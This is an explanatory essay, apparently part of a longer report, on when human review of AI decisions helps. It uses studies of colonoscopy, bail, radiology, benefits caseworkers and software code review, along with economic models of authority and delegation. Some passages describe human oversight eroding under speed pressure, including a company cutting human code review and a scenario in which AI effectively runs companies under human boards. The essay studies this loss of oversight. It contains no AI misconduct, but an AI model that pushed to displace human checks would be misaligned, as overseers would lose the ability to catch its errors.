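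A study of colonoscopy found signs that doctors lost skill within months of starting to use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined procedures performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using it to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

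The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. The result also doesn't show that patients are worse off when the AI is on, since the extra growths it finds may outnumber those the doctors no longer find on their own. But a reviewer is supposed to notice what the machine misses, which requires being able to do the job without it.

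Agencies can slow this decline. They could have caseworkers decide some claims, perhaps one in ten, without the software. They could also plant a few files in which the software's proposal is known to be wrong, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The planted files would give caseworkers a reason to keep checking and let the agency measure how many errors they catch. Someone would have to remove the files before they affected a real claimant.

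### Conditions under which reviewers help

All the judges in the bail study had access to information that the algorithm lacked, and the best ones seem to have succeeded by using it well. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. But in a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also tended to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence.

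Machines may eventually get some of the information that only human reviewers now have. The radiologists' AI lacked clinical histories because of legal and practical obstacles, which a hospital might one day remove. A benefits agency could likewise add a box to its form for facts that caseworkers often use, and let the software read it. Caseworkers would still have the advantage of knowing things that nobody thought to record, such as a claimant's obvious confusion during a phone call.

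Reviewers may also be more useful if they reach their own decision before seeing the machine's recommendation. A caseworker who already knows that the software recommends refusal may look for reasons to refuse. If she writes down her own decision first, the agency can use any disagreement to identify files that need another look. But Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between clinicians who gave their opinion first and those who gave it second, so changing the order alone may not help much. Having caseworkers decide every claim themselves would also cost about as much as not having the software.

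Agencies can save that effort by referring only the uncertain cases. Suppose the software makes 200 errors in 10,000 claims and marks 1,000 claims as uncertain, including 120 of the errors. If the caseworker from the earlier example (h = 50%, f = 2%) reviews every claim, the total rises to 296 errors. If she reviews only the uncertain ones, she corrects 60 errors and adds about 18, so the total falls to 158. She could also spend ten times as long on each file, which should help her catch more errors.

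This works only if the software tends to report low confidence when it is wrong. The other 80 errors are in claims it rated with high confidence, which no caseworker sees. The agency would need to audit a random sample of those claims to find out what was going wrong.

Two recent experiments suggest that referral is promising. Using their radiology data, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give uncertain claims to people, who could see its prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from automating the cases where the AI was confident.

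The strongest field evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists in this group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The final results, published in 2026, showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often cancers that screening missed. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports moving human attention to the riskiest cases but can't show whether the AI could have read the rest alone.

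None of these arrangements will help if the reviewer has no time. Spatola recommends that agencies test whether scrutiny is realistic under time pressure and whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure to the system. He also cites Stanford research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided. For example, a two-page explanation of a refusal is of little use to a caseworker who could have read the claim in the same time.

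### Whether two keys are safer than one

Danzig's comparison with two-factor security holds only if neither the human nor the machine can act alone. A thief who has someone's password still cannot get into the account without the phone. But if a caseworker can override the software, someone who bribes her doesn't need to tamper with it.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting the software and a 2% chance of corrupting the caseworker, and the two are independent. If both must approve a payment, the attacker succeeds about once in 5,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.02). If either can approve it alone, the attacker succeeds about 3% of the time. To get the protection Danzig describes, the agency would have to require agreement before paying and send disagreements to someone else. Honest claimants would then wait longer whenever the caseworker or the software made a mistake.

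A reviewer can also expose tampering without being very accurate. If a hacker makes the software approve 20 false claims, and a caseworker has an independent 10% chance of noticing something odd about each, she has an 88% chance of noticing at least one. So a reviewer who doesn't improve everyday accuracy could still be worth having for security. The caseworker's chances would be much worse if the false claims all looked normal in the same way, or if she had stopped reading the files.

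### A field trial

To learn whether review reduces errors in yes-or-no decisions, an agency needs to check only the files where the caseworker overrode the software. When she accepts the software's proposal, her review doesn't change the result. When she overrides it, she either corrects an error or creates one. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example at the start of this section, about 74% of her overrides were right before the upgrade and 34% after it.

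A panel could use payroll records or other evidence that arrived later to judge the overridden files, without knowing which decision came from the software. It would also need to check a random sample of accepted proposals to estimate how many errors the caseworker missed.

Testing Danzig's full claim would require a larger trial. A benefits agency could randomly assign new claims to caseworkers alone, to software alone, or to one of three forms of review:

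- the caseworker sees the software's proposal from the start
- she records her own decision first
- she sees only the uncertain claims

Each group would need about 4,100 claims to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 2.96%. In practice it would need more, because claims handled by the same caseworker are not fully independent. Where the law requires a person to decide, the agency could record the software's proposal for later comparison without putting it into effect.

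The trial should last at least a year, because a reviewer may be far more alert in her first week than in her twelfth month. The agency should test its caseworkers without the software at the beginning and end of the trial to see whether they have lost skill. It could also hire security testers to try to corrupt the software and deceive the caseworkers. Before seeing the results, it should decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, so that nobody can choose the weights to suit the outcome.

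The results would apply only to that kind of decision and that version of the software. After an upgrade, the agency could keep checking a sample of overrides at little cost. If fewer than half of the overrides were right, it would have good reason to stop reviewing every claim, unless the errors its caseworkers caught did much more harm than the ones they introduced.

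## What keeps people in place where machines could decide

An agency might keep its caseworkers reviewing claims even after a trial showed that they introduced more errors than they corrected. The law might require it, claimants might insist on it, or managers might not want to reorganise the office. Another might drop effective reviews because they took too long. Knowing whether people should decide therefore doesn't tell us whether organisations will let them. Economists who study delegation have asked why organisations leave decisions to someone else.

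### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's top executives can reject any project that a division proposes, but they often approve it unchanged because the division knows far more about it. An executive who knows little about the alternatives risks choosing something worse, so she does better to agree as long as the division's aims are not too different from her own.

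Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. Aghion and Tirole take this idea from Weber, who noticed that officials can control much of what a bureaucracy does without owning any of it. They add that a superior with too many responsibilities has little time to learn about each one, and so approves many poor proposals.

Their theory concerns people, but it also applies to a caseworker who approves forty of the software's proposals a day. She has the formal authority, but the software has most of the real authority. In the World Economic Forum article *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, a technology executive, describes the same situation in companies. A recruiter approves a shortlist and a credit officer signs a loan, but the software has already ranked the options and summarised the evidence. Bader's article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens.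 If he is right, a company could keep every human decision-maker in their post and still hand most of its decisions to machines.

A superior can also give up her formal authority on purpose. If she promises not to overrule a subordinate, he has more reason to investigate the options, because she can't discard his work. In return, she has to accept that he will sometimes choose what suits him.

### Leaving a decision to a person so that she keeps looking

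*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies this reasoning to an owner who can give the final say to an employee or an AI system.

Suppose a company has a vacancy, and the best candidate would be worth B to it. The hiring manager has her own favourite, who would be worth a smaller amount, αB. Software identifies the company's best candidate with probability E. The manager identifies her favourite with probability e, which depends on how hard she looks. If neither finds anyone, the company hires nobody and gains nothing.

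If the manager has the final say, she hires her favourite when she has found one and otherwise accepts the software's choice. The company can expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB

If the software has the final say, the company can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Whether the manager or the software has the final say affects who is hired only when both have found someone, and then the software's choice is worth more. So the software should always have the final say if the manager would put the same effort into searching either way, but she puts in less when the software can overrule her.

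For example, let B be $10,000, α be 0.9 and E be 0.5, and suppose the company's best candidate would please the manager half as much as her own favourite. Hiring her favourite is worth 1 to her, and in a simple version of the model, her chance of finding her favourite equals what she gains by looking. If she has the final say and doesn't look, the software finds someone half the time, which is worth 0.25 to her on average, so looking gains her 0.75. If the software has the final say, looking helps her only in the half of cases where the software finds nobody, so it gains her 0.5.

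The company can then expect $8,000 if the manager decides and $7,250 if the software does. It should leave the decision to her, even though her choices are worse for the company than the software's.

The company might do better still without the software. The manager would then gain the full 1 by looking, so she would always find her favourite, and the company would get $9,000. With these numbers, the software is worth having only if it finds the best candidate more than about 89% of the time, and in that case it should also make the final decision.

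Athey and colleagues conclude that an owner may deliberately choose a less reliable AI than the best available. The owner may even choose one biased towards options the employee dislikes, to make her work harder to avoid them. These results are theoretical, and the paper gives no example of a company that has done either. But Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger that motivates them, that people who rely on an AI system will "fall asleep at the wheel". Experiments on reviewers have found something similar.

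The model considers only who has the final say. The owner could also pay the manager a bonus for hires who do well, or check her work by planting test applications, and would then have less reason to leave her the decision. The argument also stops applying when E reaches 1, because the software then never needs the manager's help and the owner lets it decide. The need to keep people alert can therefore explain why they keep decisions while machines are mediocre, but not why they would keep them once machines no longer need help.

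### Whether better prediction makes judgement more valuable

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish prediction from judgement, the ability to decide how much each outcome matters. Judgement might give people a more lasting role. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it often become more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. If machines lower the price of prediction, judgement may become more valuable.

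*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, each fraud costs the bank $500, and the bank can't tell risky payments from safe ones. It should approve them all, whether embarrassing an honest customer with a refusal costs it $20 or $100. Now suppose software identifies a payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it costs $50 on average. Refusing it costs $18 on average if embarrassing an honest customer costs $20, but $90 if it costs $100. The right choice now depends on which figure is correct, so better prediction has given the bank a reason to pay for judgement about that cost.

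If the software kept improving until it was certain about every payment, the bank would refuse the fraudulent ones and no longer have to consider the risk of embarrassing an honest customer. Better prediction can therefore first raise the value of judgement and later reduce it. In their model, Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement complement each other as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

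In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgement into two skills. The first is noticing an opportunity to start or improve something, and in their model better tools always make it more valuable. The second is knowing what to do in a given situation. Better tools usually make this more valuable too, but may not if people respond by putting in much less effort. They also suggest that better tools may make full automation less likely, because someone has to specify the judgement before a machine can act alone.

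Some evidence supports this theory. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) cites an experiment in a university debating competition, where generative AI made strong debaters 12% more likely to win but did little for weak ones. In a call centre, by contrast, AI raised novices' productivity by 34% and made little difference to experienced staff. The paper suggests that debaters needed judgement to pick out the AI's good ideas, whereas the call centre's AI supplied predictions that novices could not yet make themselves. However, the studies measured debates won and customers' problems solved, not judgement, so this explanation is an interpretation.

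None of this helps human decision-makers if machines can also judge. The 2019 chapter assumed that only people could, because AI then had almost no way to work out what a person values. In a 2025 interview, Euchner and Agrawal's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal still held that only people can weigh values and trade-offs. But the 2025 paper on "bicycles for the mind" treats generative AI as supplying some of both kinds of judgement.

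The bank's software could estimate the cost of a wrongful refusal by counting how many customers close their accounts after one. It might do this better than a manager who relied on the last angry phone call. If machines can supply judgement cheaply, then judgement, like clean water, may be very valuable but provide few jobs.

People would still have to supply some values. A government can't learn from records of closed accounts how much it should care about wrongly refusing a refugee, but a legislature can settle that in advance, as it can with the value of drivers' time. Organisations may also automate too much. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows that people will sometimes delegate a decision to a machine even when human input would have improved it.

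### Liability, customers, jobs and reorganisation

Other reasons for keeping people don't depend on how well they decide. The simplest is the law, since a firm that must offer human review has to employ someone to do it.

Liability can have the same effect without any such rule. Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 decisions a year and would save $4 on each by dropping human approval. If its own liability cover would then cost $600,000 more a year, it should keep the approvals, even if they make no difference to accuracy. The premium might be higher only because underwriters have decades of claims involving human professionals and few involving machines that act alone, in which case it would fall as data accumulated. If courts treated a missing human signature as evidence of negligence, the premium could stay high for much longer.

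Customers may also want to deal with a person. A widower closing his wife's bank account may prefer to talk to someone, even if software would make the same decisions faster. Some companies will sell human attention as a luxury, as tailors do with hand stitching. Public agencies can't easily charge extra for it, so taxpayers would have to be willing to pay for it.

Aghion and Tirole point out that employees value authority, so letting them keep some can substitute for higher pay. In their model, employers should delegate the decisions that matter a lot to employees and little to the firm. A hospital might let senior doctors keep the final say over routine prescriptions because they would otherwise leave. As software improves, this arrangement costs the hospital more, and eventually it might prefer to raise the doctors' salaries. Managers who choose what to automate are also unlikely to choose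 their own jobs first.

Finally, reorganising costs money. A benefits agency that removes its caseworkers must change its computer systems, train the remaining staff and decide who will handle complaints. Euchner and Agrawal distinguish software that replaces one tool in an existing process from software that lets an industry redesign the whole process, as Uber did with taxis. Giving caseworkers new software replaces a tool, but removing the caseworkers is closer to redesigning the process, and many organisations will put that off.

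### Why approval becomes the target

These forces work against a pressure that grows as machines get faster. If people need a share h of the time a process takes, and machines do the rest s times as fast as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the idea in 1967 to argue that adding processors has limited benefits. Suppose a process takes 100 hours, including five for human approval.

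| Speed of the rest | Total time | Overall speed-up | Approval's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 hours | 1 | 5% |
| 10 times faster | 14.5 hours | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 times faster | 6 hours | 16.8 | 84% |
| Instant | 5 hours | 20 | 100% |

If approval takes five hours of a 100-hour process, faster machines can speed up the whole process at most twentyfold. At the start, halving the approval time would reduce the total by only 2.5%, and few managers would bother. Once the rest is instant, the same change would halve the total, because approval is the only step left that takes time, even though the reviewers are no slower than before.

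The formula concerns how long one case takes. An organisation can handle more cases by hiring more reviewers to work in parallel, though their wages may then become most of its costs. The pressure also depends on how much harm a delay does. Someone waiting for a pension would hardly notice a five-hour delay, but it might matter to a firm trying to release a product before its competitor. Such competition drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, because each firm that removes an approval puts the firms that still wait for one at a greater disadvantage.

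### What organisations have done

Software companies provide the best evidence so far, because programmers routinely review one another's work. A programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", which a colleague usually reads and approves before the change becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers were to use AI to double, within a year, the number of requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

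The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21 requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of all requests as AI-written. AI accounted for only part of this growth. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI had raised output by 46%.

The company's requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, commenting on 39% of requests at first but only 21% by the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and automatically approve some requests.

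The company removed people because they could not keep up, not because it had shown that their reviews were useless. Quality did not suddenly drop afterwards, as measured by the share of changes developers had to undo. But this measure misses undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. He et al. consider their estimates an upper bound on the industry average, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

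The same study suggests that old systems slow automation. Using AI raised output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the study weighted results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI heavily rather than how reviewers treat AI's work. For contributors whom the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. These contributors already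 received less review than others in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, when their rate was about 50%.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that StrongDM, a security software company, tells its AI agents that people must not review code. There are no measured results to show whether this rule works. In the paper's survey, developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not find it any easier to keep up with the volume.

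Other organisations have removed people and then brought them back. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide that claimants had committed fraud, often without any employee looking at the case. The agency then restored human review. The state later re-examined 22,427 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

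Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person, though the assistant still handled most enquiries.

Michigan brought people back because its software made bad decisions, and Klarna did so at least partly because its service got worse. Neither case shows that an organisation will keep people once machines do the job well. The software company's case is more informative on that point, since it reduced human review when its machines seemed good enough.

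General adoption figures don't settle the matter either, because a firm counts as a user whether its AI drafts emails or refuses loans. The World Economic Forum article cites data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier.

### Keeping roles or keeping boards

A firm could decide in advance which people to keep instead of waiting until they fall behind. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a procedure for doing so. They work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, but the proposal isn't the bank's policy.

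Each role goes through five tests. The first asks whether automating it would bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The other four score different risks from 0 to 1, and a role fails if its score reaches 0.70:

- If the firm would lose too much knowledge that nobody has written down, or would cope too badly when its systems failed, it keeps the human role.
- If regulators require human oversight or may do so later, AI does the work and a person supervises.
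- If customers or staff would lose too much trust, AI assists and a person decides.

A role that passes all five still gets a human supervisor if a weighted average of the four risks is 0.60 or more.

For a British loan officer, the regulatory score combines the consequences for customers (1.00), the strictness of the rules (0.913) and the cost of bringing people back later (0.40). The proposal weights these at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives a score of about 0.85, so a person must supervise.

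The proposal also describes four hypothetical internal jobs in which automation would save 50%. A firm that considered only costs would automate them all. Under the proposal, it would automate invoice entry but keep the people who sort urgent computer incidents, because that job has a resilience score of 0.82. It would also keep the senior engineers who review the design of its systems, and give AI assistance to the people who coach managers.

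The laboratory's staff set the weights and thresholds by consensus, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have no results yet from testing the procedure against real decisions. They admit that a firm could adjust the settings until it got the answer it wanted, so they propose that someone sign for every change.

The procedure also handles long processes poorly. It issues a warning when automated steps take up at least 80% of the working time, because the firm may be losing the ability to manage without them. But the warning disappears if regulation requires a person at any step, even if that person has no time to read the files and could not take over the whole process.

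*Looking back from 2041*, a scenario posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a future in which the law keeps people on company boards. Companies automate tasks, then the management of those tasks, and those that are slow to adopt the technology go out of business because they can't compete on price. By 2041, AI manages many companies under a board of directors, and nearly every country still requires the directors to be human. But the directors increasingly let AI do much or all of their work. The post stresses that this is one possible future, not a prediction.

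The Santander proposal keeps people in jobs where they have knowledge the machines lack, which gives them some real authority. In the scenario, people stay at the top with formal authority but depend on AI for nearly everything they know. Patel's shareholders would face the same difficulty with an automated firm. A board could do more if it had its own auditors and some staff who still understood the work, and the Santander procedure might help it choose those staff.

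But the scenario also shows why a firm might abandon the procedure. A firm that keeps its senior engineers gives up a 50% saving on their work every year to protect itself against a failure that may not happen for a decade. A competitor that takes the saving can charge less in the meantime. Careful firms would be more likely to survive if regulators or insurers imposed the same costs on all firms.

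### How to tell why people are still there

If organisations keep people because people decide better than software, human approval should become rarer as software improves and last longest where people correct the most mistakes. Data on adoption could show whether organisations keep them for some other reason.

One way to measure the law's effect is to compare places that use the same software under different laws. Suppose a person approves 60% of loan decisions in both Britain and Germany, and Britain then loosens its rules. Two years later the share is 30% in Britain and 55% in Germany. If the share would otherwise have changed equally in both countries, the change in the law accounts for about 25 percentage points of Britain's drop. Comparing the same insurer's branches before and after a change in premiums could similarly show the effect of liability.

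New firms provide another comparison because they have no posts to protect and no old process to reorganise. If new lenders used the same software as old ones and had similar customers and error rates, but employed far fewer people to approve loans, habit and self-interest would probably explain much of the difference. Researchers would have to allow for failed firms, since new lenders that automated recklessly might go bankrupt before anyone counted them.

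A company could learn whether customers want a person by offering human and machine service at different prices. If most people chose the human service when it was free but only 5% did when it cost $3, the demand for human contact would be real but too weak to keep many people employed.

The most useful data would come from the approvals. Organisations could record how long each one takes, how often the reviewer overrides the software, and how often she is right. If reviewers spend eight seconds on each file and almost never disagree, the organisation is probably not keeping them for their judgement. They might still deter fraud or be ready to take over in an emergency, so researchers would need to test for both. If the reviewers failed those tests and the organisation still kept them, its reasons would probably be the law, insurance, customers or internal politics.
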